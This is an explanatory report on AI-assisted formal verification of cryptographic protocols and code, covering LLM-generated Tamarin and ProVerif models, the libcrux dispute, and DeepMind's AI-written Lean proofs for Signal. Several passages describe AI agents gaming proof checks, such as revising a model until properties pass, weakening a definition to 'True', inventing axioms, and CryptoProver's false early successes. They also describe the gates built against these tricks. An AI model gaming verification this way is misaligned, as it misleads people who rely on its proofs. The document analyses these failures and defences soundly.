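The researchers tried four language models on 18 protocols. A protocol counted as a success if Tamarin accepted the file and every property gave the expected result:

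| Language model | Files accepted | Successes | Corrections per protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 | 9 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 14 | 0.7 |

With GPT-5.5, the reviewer made only 12 corrections, 11 of them for KEMTLS. The researchers judged 99.96% of the fields GPT-5.5 filled in to be acceptable, but this figure does not count details it left out.

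GPT-5.5 did less well when its formal models were compared with ones written by hand. The researchers broke each file into small structural elements and measured how far the two versions overlapped using the F1 score, which is 1 for identical sets and falls with every missing or extra element. The average was 0.714 for the setup and origin of values, 0.656 for the use of cryptography, 0.560 for the structure of messages, and only 0.478 for the checks that parties make before trusting a message. Two experts would also write somewhat different files, so a score below 1 does not prove an error. But missing checks caused several of the flaws described in earlier sections.

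Some of the differences are clearly errors, including those in the files for EDHOC and SSH, which are both among the 14 successes. The generated file for EDHOC, a key exchange for small devices, has a single process that plays both parties. It sends the first message, writes the reply, and verifies its own signature without receiving anything from the network, so the attacker has no chance to interfere with the reply. The SSH file later treats values that the server has just created as if they had come from the other party, and it omits the user login.

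The reviewer had not corrected either summary, and the researchers rated every field in both as acceptable. The faults therefore probably entered when the system turned the approved summaries into SAPIC+ code. Mao and colleagues had proved the corresponding steps of AutoSM sound, but the Protocol IR researchers say their system still lacks a validated translation. Until it has one, someone needs to review the generated code as well as the summary.

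Other files described the messages correctly but assumed a weaker attacker. For Tamarin's two-message example, the GPT-5.5 version has the same messages as the manual one but leaves out repeated sessions and the attacker's ability to steal a long-term key. Omissions like these can reverse the verifier's verdict, as the first section showed. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR* concludes that generated files are useful as drafts but cannot directly replace manual ones.

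When Tamarin rejects a file, the system can automatically fix syntax and inconsistent declarations, but it must go back to the person before adding a check, moving a label or weakening the attacker. If Tamarin finds an attack, the system compares it with the attacks listed in the summary instead of assuming that the file is wrong. Without these restrictions, a language model told to get a proof could remove whatever makes the proof fail.

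A person may have to review the summary more than once, because approval given at the start would not cover later changes to the specification. *ShannonProver*, a paper about language models that write computational proofs, notes that experts often discover the definitions they need only during the proof, when a lemma turns out to be hard to state, and then go back and change the specification.

The researchers also applied Protocol IR to three cases outside its benchmark. One was GitHub Actions, a service that builds and deploys software automatically, where they compared policies for how a privileged job chooses a file that an earlier job produced. A job that chooses by name alone can accept a file from an unrelated job. Requiring the file to come from the job that triggered the deployment prevents this, but that job could have been started from an outsider's copy of the project. Only a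 policy that also checks the repository and branch blocked both problems, and a further lemma confirmed that legitimate deployments still worked. All nine results were as expected. Both problems were already documented, so the case shows that the system can express them, not that it would have discovered them.

### From Bluetooth apps to ProVerif

Program code lacks the ambiguity of prose. *What You "Code" Is What We "Prove"* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to translate the code of Android apps into formal models for ProVerif. The apps use Bluetooth Low Energy, which connects phones to devices such as fitness trackers, lights and medical monitors. Bluetooth has its own encryption, but developers decide how their app and device communicate on top of it, and no standard governs that part.

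VerifiaBLE, a system by Yan and colleagues, decompiles an app and extracts its Bluetooth code, including helper functions several calls away. GPT-4o turns this code into a formal model for ProVerif, with examples and grammar rules to help it correct mistakes. ProVerif then checks the model for encryption, nonces against replayed messages, and authentication. The researchers divided the work this way because earlier studies had found language models unreliable when asked directly whether code is secure.

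Of 1,050 apps, 10.2% had all three protections and 53.9% had none. Another 29.3% had encryption and nonces but no authentication, so somebody could impersonate the device or the phone. Among apps with several versions in the sample, more than 60% did not improve over time.

The researchers confirmed weaknesses on three devices they owned. A smart light, whose app had more than ten million downloads, accepted commands without encryption or authentication. A blood pressure monitor sent its readings unencrypted, so someone nearby could read them or replace them with false ones. A relay switch accepted a recorded command from a different device.

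Unlike the MASTA study, this one checked both its secure and its insecure verdicts. Yan and colleagues inspected 100 of the 107 apps that VerifiaBLE had classified as secure and 100 that it had classified as insecure. All the insecure verdicts were right, as were 96 of the secure ones. Some of the four apps wrongly classified as secure used encryption in an insecure mode. ProVerif normally treats encryption as perfect, so a faithful translation of such an app would still pass.

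The accuracy is surprisingly good for GPT-4o, which produced only one valid file in the Protocol IR test. But this task was easier, because VerifiaBLE checks for three known protections and many of the apps lack them entirely. Finding that an app sends everything unencrypted is much simpler than finding Lowe's attack. The manual inspection also assessed the apps, not the formal models. "Insecure" means only that a protection is missing. An app that reads a public beacon may not need authentication, and Bluetooth's own encryption may protect some of the others.

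According to its description, VerifiaBLE requires GPT-4o to revise its file if it contains errors "or security properties are not satisfied". This could have produced wrong secure verdicts, because a failed property is the correct result for an insecure app. Revising the file until it passes is what Protocol IR forbids. The revisions evidently did little damage, since VerifiaBLE classified most apps as insecure and only four of its secure verdicts were wrong. They might do more damage with a more capable language model, which would be better at getting a file to pass.

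### Reviews without a verifier

Protocol verifiers can't check whether a formal model matches a prose description, but a person or another language model can. The Protocol IR researchers plan to have a language model compare the generated file with the original description and look for missing steps and unsupported assumptions.

*Fyan* (2026), which deals with the same problem for mathematical documents, explains why such a review should lean towards suspicion. If it wrongly rejects a faithful formal statement, the system has to rewrite it, which takes little work. If it wrongly accepts an unfaithful one, nobody looks at it again, and every later proof that uses it is about a different theorem. *Fyan* replaces a single overall judgment with a structured audit. In one test, there were 22 items that only the audit classified correctly. Six of them had structural errors that a general reading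 had missed, such as errors in what a statement applies to. A similar audit of a protocol would go through each message, check and key in turn instead of asking whether the file looks right.

A language model can also review a design or proof directly, without a formal model. Mohnblatt (2026), in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, recounts a case from a collection published by Google Research, in which language models acted as adversarial reviewers. They found a bug that human readers had missed in a paper on SNARGs, which are very short proofs that a computation is correct. ProVerif would not have found the bug, because it was in the cryptographic argument itself. But an expert has to check the reasoning in such a report, whereas an attack trace lists steps that somebody can replay. A single success also doesn't show how many bugs the same reviewers would miss.

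*From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026) measured both the reviewers' misses and their false alarms. The study concerns hardware for post-quantum cryptography, not protocols, but a protocol study could copy its test. The language model had found some of the flaws before, so for a fairer test, a script planted new ones by changing a single line at random, for example by deleting a term or reversing a comparison. The script kept a change only if the hardware still passed its functional tests but failed a security check. The flaws were in two parts of the design, one that verifies signatures and one that has custody of keys.

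| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole design, plain request: missing checks on the signature's "hint" | Found in 3 of 6 sessions |
| Whole design, plain request: unchecked numbers in the signature | Found in 1 of 6 |
| Whole design, request with claims that pointed to the flawed parts | Each found in 6 of 6 |
| Planted flaw in signature verification, reviewer told which part to examine | Found in 20 of 20 |
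| Planted flaw in custody, reviewer told which part to examine | Found in 3 of 20 |
| Clean code | False alarm in 3 of 24 |

The false alarms are few enough for an engineer to investigate them all. The misses are a bigger problem because they depend heavily on where the flaw is and how someone words the request. The study suggests, but did not test, that the result on custody was poor because the planted flaws were far from the comments stating the rules they broke. Most of the flaws in signature verification were next to such a comment, while those in custody were 13 to 59 lines away. If so, a designer could get a flaw past such a reviewer by leaving out the comment.

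A formal check caught every planted custody flaw, but only because the script had discarded any the check missed, so the results are not a fair comparison of the two methods. In 17 of 20 sessions, a reviewer looked at the right part of the design and did not report the flaw in it, so a clean review is weak evidence that a design is sound. An engineer who reran the review several times would be more likely to find the flaw, but would still not know how many reruns were enough.

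## The libcrux library: flaws in software described as formally verified

A proof about a protocol's design does not cover the program that implements it, but programs can also be formally verified. Cryspen has formally verified parts of libcrux, its Rust library of cryptographic primitives. In February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi began publishing reports of flaws in the library. He had previously written the ProVerif and CryptoVerif study of TLS 1.3 with Bruno Blanchet and Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who is Cryspen's chief research scientist.

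Some versions of Kobeissi's texts call the company CE Labs. According to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), CE Labs is a cryptographic engineering spin-off that started in June 2026, after most of these events. Cryspen has since renamed itself pereq.

### How a proof about code works

ML-KEM is the standardized version of Kyber, the KEM in Signal's PQXDH handshake. The standard, FIPS 203, describes it in prose and pseudocode. To verify an implementation, a verification engineer rewrites the standard as a formal specification, a set of mathematical functions in a proof language such as F*. A programmer writes a fast version in Rust. Cryspen's tool hax then translates the Rust code into F*, and F* checks a proof that the translated code never crashes and computes the same results as the specification.

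F* checks only this last step. Someone still has to judge whether the formal specification matches the standard. Users also have to trust hax to preserve the meaning of the Rust code, and trust the compiler, the processor and every part of the program that has no proof. Cryspen's *Core-models* acknowledges that verification always has to assume something about the software it depends on.

Developers can shrink the trusted base but not remove it. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents are very good at finding faults in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers dealt with soundness bugs in the kernel in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Under close supervision, Claude wrote a proof that one of them, con-leche, accepts no contradictions. But the official kernel checked that proof, and a compiler bug could still make con-leche accept something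 false. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that the 2026 proofs about Signal's compiled code rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor descriptions.

### Nine flaws outside the proofs

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, another Cryspen library, which encrypts messages to a public key. Eleven were new, and nine of the thirteen are in code that had no proof.

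One of the nine flaws caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, the part of the protocol that keeps replacing the keys during a conversation. Computers can store the bytes of a number in either of two orders, and libcrux's backends (versions of the code for different processors) did not consistently use the same one. Cryspen had worked with Signal on a formal analysis of the ratchet, but a symbolic model of the ratchet's messages contains no bytes, so it could not reveal this bug. A proof about the code could have revealed it if the proof had covered the backends involved.

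In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's implementation of ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, produced different keys from the same seed on two ARM computers. The library uses a processor instruction to speed up the hash function SHA-3. On processors without that instruction, it switches to a fallback, which passed the wrong arguments and corrupted the hashes. The fallback had no proof, so any proof about code that relies on it has to assume its results are correct.

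Kobeissi also found that hpke-rs numbers its messages with a 32-bit counter. In released software, the counter silently returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and encryption then reuses old numbers, as in the attack on WPA2. The code did check for this, but it compared the counter with a number too large for it to reach. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, argues that formal verification isn't designed to catch such bugs. That seems wrong here, because hax requires a proof that an ordinary addition cannot overflow, so anyone who had tried to verify this function would have run into the problem.

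Another flaw was in the code around a verified primitive. When libcrux's AES-GCM decryption received an altered message, it correctly returned an error. An unverified wrapper then crashed the program instead of passing the error on, although the correct line was already in the code, commented out.

### Correct code and a wrong specification

Kobeissi places the other four flaws in verified specification and proof code. The easiest to follow is a rounding error. ML-KEM compresses numbers below 3329 to d bits and later restores them approximately. To round a division to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor first and then drops the remainder:

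```
compress(x)   = (2^d · x + 1664) / 3329
decompress(x) = (3329 · x + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d
```

Cryspen's formal specification used 1664, about half of 3329, for both compression and decompression. This is right for compression, but decompression has a different divisor, so with d = 1 the specification turned 0 into 832. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* claims that the specification disagreed with the standard on every input at all five settings of d that it lists. The formula is clearly wrong, but this claim is slightly exaggerated, since 0 still correctly gives 0 when d is 11.

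The Rust code had the right formula, so it did not match the faulty specification, and any attempt to prove a match should have failed. F* never checked the proof because the build settings listed the relevant module as "admitted", which tells F* to accept the module's proofs without checking them. Cryspen's table of verification results nevertheless marked the module as proved correct. The error had been in the specification since August 2024. A second error introduced on the same day, a missing conversion step in the encryption function, went undetected for the same reason.

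The third flaw is a lemma stating that each 12-bit number read by a function fits in a single bit. F* did not check the lemma because the default settings skip slow modules, and Symbolic Software found no automated check that included them. Cryspen's table again listed the module as fully verified, although a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* does not check the proofs.

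In these three cases, running the proofs would probably have been enough. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes an AI agent doing this for another ML-KEM implementation, in the library SymCrypt. The code asserted that a value was always below 3329. The agent found a counterexample in which the value was exactly 3329, then proved the corrected statement.

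The fourth flaw is harder to detect by running F*. A specification of multiplication in ML-DSA is wrong, and the proofs for Intel's AVX2 instructions rely on it as an axiom. F* does not check axioms, so it can verify every step of such a proof and still accept a false conclusion.

### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan (2026) replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* a week after Kobeissi's first post, before the errors in the specifications became public. He wrote that using formal verification does not mean a library will have no bugs, and that he had learned to be precise about its guarantees and to resist simplifying them for a wider audience.

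Bhargavan's main evidence was HACL*, an older verified library that he helped develop and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified F* code, and added 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, they found errors in the specifications twice. More often, users found bugs in the unverified part, for instance in how it handled byte order. Bhargavan argues that the proofs let reviewers concentrate on much less code.

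He described libcrux as young software in pre-release. Cryspen had verified many of the core modules of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but not the whole library. Users still had to trust the system libraries, the Rust compiler, hax and F*, and there was no proof that the compiled program resists timing attacks. The libcrux documentation makes most of these points too. It marks each part of the library with a badge showing its verification status and warns that the Rust code around verified HACL* algorithms may have no proof.

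Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs, both in unverified code. He had written the faulty SHA-3 fallback himself, but his tests missed it because he ran them on modern ARM computers, which don't use the fallback. He added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and he did not mention hpke-rs.

Whether that last statement is true depends on what counts as verified code. In a narrow sense it is true, because none of the three ML-KEM errors made the Rust code produce a wrong result. But Cryspen had listed modules as verified when F* had not checked their proofs, and a user would reasonably have expected more from that label. Bhargavan also wrote that the developers accept a change to the repository only after all the code passes verification. Symbolic Software's account of the build settings contradicts this, and Cryspen does not seem to have answered it publicly.

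### Who told whom

Cryspen fixed the SHA-3 bug in 2025 without publishing a security advisory, but an outside developer, Joe Birr-Pixton, filed one. Cryspen's *Security Policy* now promises an advisory for every release with bug fixes, starting in February 2026, because any bug in a cryptographic library may be a vulnerability. With this change, Cryspen concedes much of Kobeissi's complaint about disclosure, though Bhargavan presented it only as a clarification.

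The two sides also disagree about how Kobeissi reported the flaws. According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), Cryspen closed four public submissions that contained his fixes, called them irresponsible, blocked his company and then copied the fixes without credit. In its policy, Cryspen asks people to report vulnerabilities privately and warns that it will close submissions that don't follow this rule. The text dates from around the time of the dispute, so it doesn't show whether the rule already applied. The complaint about credit is at least partly wrong. GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), a copy of Cryspen's advisory for libcrux, names Kobeissi as the first person to report two of the flaws and was last changed a week before his complaint.

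The severity is also disputed. Kobeissi says that a missing check on public keys in hpke-rs lets an attacker make session keys predictable. Cryspen's advisory includes a fix for this and credits him with reporting it, as Wiz's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* shows. But the severity rating in GCVE's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* reflects only a risk of interrupted service and no effect on confidentiality.

Kobeissi has a commercial interest in this dispute. His company sells security audits and formal verification, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs. Symbolic Software's *hpke-ng* (2026) advertises the new library as faster and smaller than hpke-rs. His commercial interest is a good reason to be careful with his descriptions of Cryspen's motives. It matters much less for the bugs, since anyone can check the rounding formula with a calculator.

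### What can go wrong in the translation

In April 2026, Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, turned to hax itself. He wrote five small programs that pass ordinary functional tests and that hax translates without a warning, but whose F* versions leave out or misrepresent something important for security. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports what happened when he ran F* with full checking:

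| Example | Gap | F* result |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA signing | Loop with no measure of progress | Failed |
| ML-KEM sampling | Same, and F* has no definition of this kind of loop | Failed |
| ML-KEM arithmetic | Overflow stops the program in F* but not in released software | Passed |
| Ed25519 key preparation | False assumption in the code | Passed |
| ChaCha20 encryption | F* has no definition of bit rotation | Passed |

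The first two gaps concern loops that might run forever. To prove that a loop ends, the programmer supplies a number that gets smaller on each pass. Without one, hax uses the constant 0, so F* would have to prove that 0 is less than 0. Kobeissi argues that F* can then prove nothing about the loop. In ML-DSA, the affected loop discards signatures that would reveal information about the private key.

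This problem is easier to notice than Kobeissi's account suggests. Cryspen's *Verifying a while loop in Hax/Lean* (2026), a tutorial from three months earlier, shows the resulting error and how to fix it, and Cryspen explains elsewhere that the default "always fails" in F* too. Kobeissi attributes the failures in his two examples to an unrelated limitation of F*, and notes that projects often admit modules with such loops. If so, the danger comes mainly from skipping the check, as happened with the ML-KEM specification.

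The Ed25519 example passes because hax lets a programmer add an assumption without proving it. Kobeissi's program sets a bit that it should clear, then assumes that the bit is clear. F* can then prove any later property of the function, because anything follows from a contradiction. Kobeissi classifies the ability to add unproven assumptions as a feature of hax, not a bug. It is useful for working on an unfinished proof, but an AI agent under pressure to finish one could misuse it. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, a system that guards against such misuse by automatically rejecting a proof if the agent has weakened the specification, invented an axiom or made the verifier accept something without proof.

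The encryption code in the ChaCha20 example is correct. But the only property of rotation available to F* is that rotating a 32-bit number gives another 32-bit number, so F* would also accept code that rotated by 15 places instead of 16. A standard test with known outputs would catch that mistake.

Kobeissi acknowledges that hax provides real verification for simpler code, such as loops with a fixed number of steps, and that F* rejected a function whose result violated its specification. He told the developers about the loop default before publishing. Cryspen does not seem to have published a direct reply to the paper. It has since released a new version of hax that can translate Rust into Lean using Aeneas, a tool Kobeissi cited as an example of the approach needed to fix the deeper problems. According to Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026), the translation to F* still uses the old engine.

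### A flawed proof of zero knowledge

The errors in the ML-KEM specification did not affect the running code, but *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) describes a case in which the code was insecure too. The paper examines a 2023 implementation of a zero-knowledge protocol, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The implementation's developers, who included Pereira, had written machine-checked proofs in EasyCrypt, a tool for computational proofs, and compiled the result into a program they described as high-assurance.

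The proof of soundness was wrong, and an attacker could convince an honest party of a false statement, which soundness is supposed to rule out. The definition of zero knowledge was also too weak, so a program could satisfy it and still let the other party recover the secret. Oechsner and colleagues found a further gap in the handwritten proof that the EasyCrypt version was based on. That gap could also expose the secret, depending on how one reads the protocol and its security claim.

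These problems can occur without a fault in the checker like the one in Tamarin's support for XOR. EasyCrypt had a definition that did not express what users needed, much as ProVerif had an authentication property for TLS 1.3 that allowed the Selfie attack. Oechsner and colleagues recommend scrutinizing the models and assumptions behind machine-checked proofs, and offer advice for reviewers and users of such tools.

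### Stating what has a proof

Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified cryptographic library of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and found the same five types of failure at the boundary between verified and unverified code. He judged that the main difference was how the developers managed these failures. AWS documented its assumptions systematically, ran its proofs automatically as the code changed, and stated clearly what the proofs covered.

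Cryspen's detailed documentation contained many of the necessary warnings, but the page for version 0.0.3 of libcrux described it as "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". A programmer choosing a library could easily see that description and miss the badge on one of its parts. A badge also helps only if it reflects the latest automated check. For the modules with the wrong specification and the false lemma, someone had entered "yes" in a table by hand or left an old entry in place, and the build process did not correct it.

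Mathematicians now have a similar problem with proofs written by AI systems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that Lean code provides important evidence for a theorem, but that readers need to run some tests first if an AI system wrote the code. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run those tests on that code.

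## Signal in 2026: AI-written proofs about a messaging protocol's compiled code

Most of the flaws Kobeissi reported in Cryspen's libraries were in code without a proof, often just outside a verified primitive. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs that cover much more, from the security goals of Signal's whole messaging protocol down to the instructions a processor executes. AI agents wrote the proofs in a framework called AlphaProof Code, which uses Lean, as did DeepMind's earlier system for mathematics, AlphaProof.

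### How Signal keeps changing its keys

A Signal conversation begins with PQXDH, the handshake whose design Bhargavan and three colleagues had analyzed. It gives Alice and Bob a shared secret. A conversation can last for years, and if it used the same key throughout, anyone who copied that key from Alice's phone could read all of it. Signal therefore keeps replacing its keys, using a mechanism called a ratchet because it turns in only one direction. The simplest ratchet is a chain:

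```
chain key 1  ->  message key 1,  chain key 2
chain key 2  ->  message key 2,  chain key 3
```

Each arrow is a one-way function, and the phone deletes keys it no longer needs. Together these provide forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals chain key 3 cannot work backwards to the first two messages.

The thief could still compute every later key in the chain. To prevent this, Alice and Bob regularly exchange new Diffie-Hellman key shares and mix the result into their keys. A thief who has lost access to the phone and doesn't tamper with the exchange then can't compute the new keys. This recovery is called post-compromise security. A third ratchet provides the same recovery with a KEM, in case a quantum computer can one day break Diffie-Hellman. Signal calls the combination the Triple Ratchet.

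### From a security goal to an accepted proof

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe AlphaProof Code as having four parts, the first of which is an agent that writes specifications in Lean with human guidance. According to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the researchers worked with several language models to turn Signal's security goals into mathematical statements, and people reviewed every statement.

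The second part is a formal semantics of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit ARM processors, which most phones use. It defines in Lean what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. Take this instruction:

```
add w0, w0, #1
```

The instruction adds 1 to a 32-bit number, giving 0 when the number is 4,294,967,295. Any proof about a program that uses this instruction has to account for the return to zero. If the instruction is described correctly, this avoids the kind of overflow mismatch that Kobeissi found between F* and released software. Because the proof is about the compiler's output, it also removes the Rust compiler from the trusted base.

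The third part is a team of prover agents, which run on Google's language model Gemini Carbon and write the Lean proofs without human help. The fourth is a gatekeeper, which accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The kernel alone would not be enough, since an agent might make its task easier by changing a definition:

```
def Secret (k : Key) : Prop := True
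```

With this definition, every key counts as secret, so the kernel would correctly accept a proof that the session key is secret, but that proof would establish nothing about Signal.

Such shortcuts have happened in practice. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes CryptoProver, a system that wrote proofs for two cryptographic libraries. Some of its early successes turned out to be false, which the paper attributes to how the researchers had controlled the agent's permissions and context, not to its ability to prove things. The researchers then added automatic gates that accept a run only if it leaves the original files unchanged outside the parts the agent was supposed to write. The paper warns that the gates stop only the tricks somebody thought of. Lean can list every axiom that a finished proof depends on, which makes an invented axiom easy to find,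 but it has no similar command for finding a definition that is too weak.

### What the agents proved

The agents proved ten theorems, by VPNLab.io's count. Some are computational and some symbolic, and they do not cover the same attackers. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) separates the main results as follows:

| | Computational | Symbolic |
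|---|---|---|
| Part of the protocol | PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet | PQXDH |
| Attacker | Has ordinary computers | Has a quantum computer in the future |
| Properties | Messages stay confidential and authentic; forward secrecy; post-compromise security | The handshake secret stays secret |
| Primitives | Meet stated security assumptions | Ideal |

The computational results are impressive for their breadth, given that CryptoVerif could handle even the design of TLS 1.3 only in parts.

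The result about quantum computers is weaker than it may look, because the proof is only symbolic and treats the KEM as perfect. EconoTimes lists no such result for the third ratchet, even though that ratchet exists to resist quantum computers.

Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Earlier projects had mostly verified primitives in widely used software, as with HACL*, or protocols in new programs written to be verified. The agents had to work with code that Signal's programmers had not written for that purpose.

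### 250 lines of proof for each trusted line

The proofs come to about 6.5 million lines of Lean and depend on about 26,000 trusted lines, a ratio of 250 to 1. The trusted lines contain the security specifications and the description of the processor. The announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the length of the proofs as more than six million lines. Its web summary gives "over three million lines", which is probably out of date.

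The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the longer figure in a short post, *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, and writes that the work "seems like a good thing" (Schneier 2026). One of his readers, Clive Robinson, asks who is going to read six million lines, and estimates that a 350-page paperback has about 10,000 lines. By that measure, the agents wrote the equivalent of 650 paperbacks. Lean's kernel checks every step, so people only have to read the trusted lines. These would fill about 900 pages, and are almost seven times as long as the Tamarin model of SPDM.

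The trusted base's security definitions are harder to check than its descriptions of processor instructions. An engineer can test the description of an instruction by running the instruction on a real processor and comparing the results. No comparable test exists for a definition of post-compromise security, so a reader has to know what Signal's users need and notice if the definition requires less, as the definition of authentication did in the ProVerif study of TLS 1.3.

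After finishing the proofs, the agents audited them and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to review. If that means 1% of the Lean code, it is around 65,000 lines, more than twice the size of the trusted base. The marking saves reviewers time, but it can't replace reading all the trusted lines, because AI agents also decided what to mark.

The blogger Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, points out that nobody has to trust DeepMind about the proofs, since anyone can run them through Lean's small, "battle-tested" checker. This is an advantage over a verdict from ProVerif or Tamarin. "Battle-tested" slightly overstates the checker's reliability, given the soundness bugs that Lean's developers dealt with in August 2026. A careful user could also run the proofs through some of the independent kernels collected on a public Lean website, which were written by different people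 in different languages. A bug would then go unnoticed only if it affected all of them in the same way.

DeepMind says the project took four weeks and would have taken a team of experts years. VPNLab.io reports that the work partly built on earlier verification of Signal done without AI, and that Google described the method to WIRED as computationally demanding, so the short timeline does not imply a low cost. Chaudhuri told WIRED that the method is still a long way from being able to cover all the world's software.

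### Two old bugs put back

To test whether AlphaProof Code could tell insecure code from secure code, the researchers reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago into test versions of the program. For each version, the agents produced a Lean-checked proof that the program violates one of the symbolic security theorems.

According to WIRED's slightly different account, which Schneier quotes, the researchers showed that older versions of Signal "could not be formally verified". That wording could suggest that the agents tried to prove security and gave up, which would be weak evidence of a bug because agents fail to prove many true statements. A proof that the security theorem is false, however, is conclusive, much like an attack trace.

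DeepMind's test is also more convincing than MASTA's perfect score on planted flaws, which mistakes in the formal model could have inflated. The theorem holds for the current version and is false for the version with the bug. If the bug is the only difference between the two versions, it must be why the theorem fails.

The test also guards against vacuous proofs. If a specification were so weak that every program satisfied it, nobody could prove that the buggy versions violated it. The test gives this assurance only for the symbolic theorems that the bugs violated, not for the computational ones. It also covered only two bugs, both of which the researchers already knew about. The agents found no new flaws in the current code, so there is no example yet of AlphaProof Code discovering a bug in Signal that people had missed.

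### A test program instead of the app

Signal's protocol code is in a library, libsignal, which cannot run by itself. The researchers therefore wrote a small command-line program, known as a harness, that uses the library to set up a session between two people and exchange messages. They compiled the harness with libsignal version 0.105.4 and spqr, the library for the post-quantum ratchet, using the standard Rust compiler. The proofs are about the resulting binary, a single file for 64-bit ARM computers running Linux.

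The Signal app on a phone is a different file, built for Android or iOS. Chaudhuri and colleagues expect their results to carry over if the app runs the protocol code unchanged. This is reasonable, but a compiler may choose different instructions for a different system. Applying the results to the app therefore requires trusting the compiler, which the proofs about the harness don't require. A new version of libsignal would also produce a new binary, and someone would have to check that the proofs still work.

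WhatsApp also uses the Signal protocol, and some headlines said that DeepMind had proved WhatsApp's encryption secure. VPNLab.io points out that the proofs cover Signal's own code and do not apply to WhatsApp's software.

The researchers left out several other things, any of which could contain a serious flaw. The examples in the table are hypothetical:

| Left out | A flaw the proofs would not rule out |
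|---|---|
| Group chats | A former member can still read new messages |
| The Android and iOS apps | The app sends a message to the wrong contact |
| Use on several devices | An attacker adds a laptop to somebody's account |
| Key generation | The random numbers are predictable, so an attacker can guess the keys |
| Side channels | The time a calculation takes reveals part of a key |
| Security of the primitives | Somebody finds a mathematical attack on the KEM |

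Key generation is probably the most important omission from the protocol code itself. Every theorem about a secret key assumes the attacker could not have guessed the key at the start.

Ganglani adds that a program proven to follow chosen security rules can still have bugs, such as crashes and memory leaks. A program that never delivered a message would keep every message secret. Similarly, the byte-order bug in libcrux that caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet would have kept the affected messages secret while preventing users from reading them.

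### Signal Shot

Signal had already joined Signal Shot, a project with a similar aim. Its partners are Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. In a 2026 presentation, Lean's developers describe the project as a public "moonshot" to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. People lead the work and use AI as one of several tools.

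Signal Shot uses Aeneas, as the SymCrypt project does, to translate the Rust source code into Lean functions, and its proofs are about those functions. Users therefore have to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler, whereas DeepMind's proofs don't depend on either. But a proof about the source code applies to every kind of device if the compiler works correctly. The two sets of proofs would complement each other, since DeepMind's rules out compiler errors in one binary and Signal Shot's would cover the source code from which all the binaries are compiled.

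Much of the presentation is about speed. To prove something about a program, Lean first has to turn the code and its specification into a list of smaller statements, and this step had always become too slow for large programs. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced the problem to a tiny example:

```
input b
a := b
a := a + a;  a := a - b     (repeat n times)
```

The last line doubles `a` and then subtracts `b`, so `a` always ends up equal to `b` again. A person sees this at once for any n, but with Lean's usual framework, proof time grew faster than the program's length. The developers built a new framework, SymM, in which proof time grows in proportion to length for up to 1,000 repetitions. Without it, they write, verifying something as large as Signal would be "too slow and painful".

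A smaller project in the same presentation illustrates how people and AI can share this kind of work. The computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify part of Move, a language for smart contracts. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. AlphaProof Code produced more than 160 times as many lines in about the same time. However, line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, because an agent may write a hundred lines where one would be enough with a better tool or a cleverer lemma.

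Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, welcomed the DeepMind result. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明* (2026), quotes him as saying that earlier verification efforts had to keep their scope small, and that confirming the running code strictly matched the design had taken a lot of manual work. He called the automatic translation of real code into Lean theorems a major breakthrough. Kret knows the code well, but he is an executive of the company that makes it, so he is not an independent judge. DeepMind's project also overlaps with Signal Shot, since Kohli and Chaudhuri, who announced DeepMind's result, both sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library that Signal Shot uses.

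### Getting the formal model from the program

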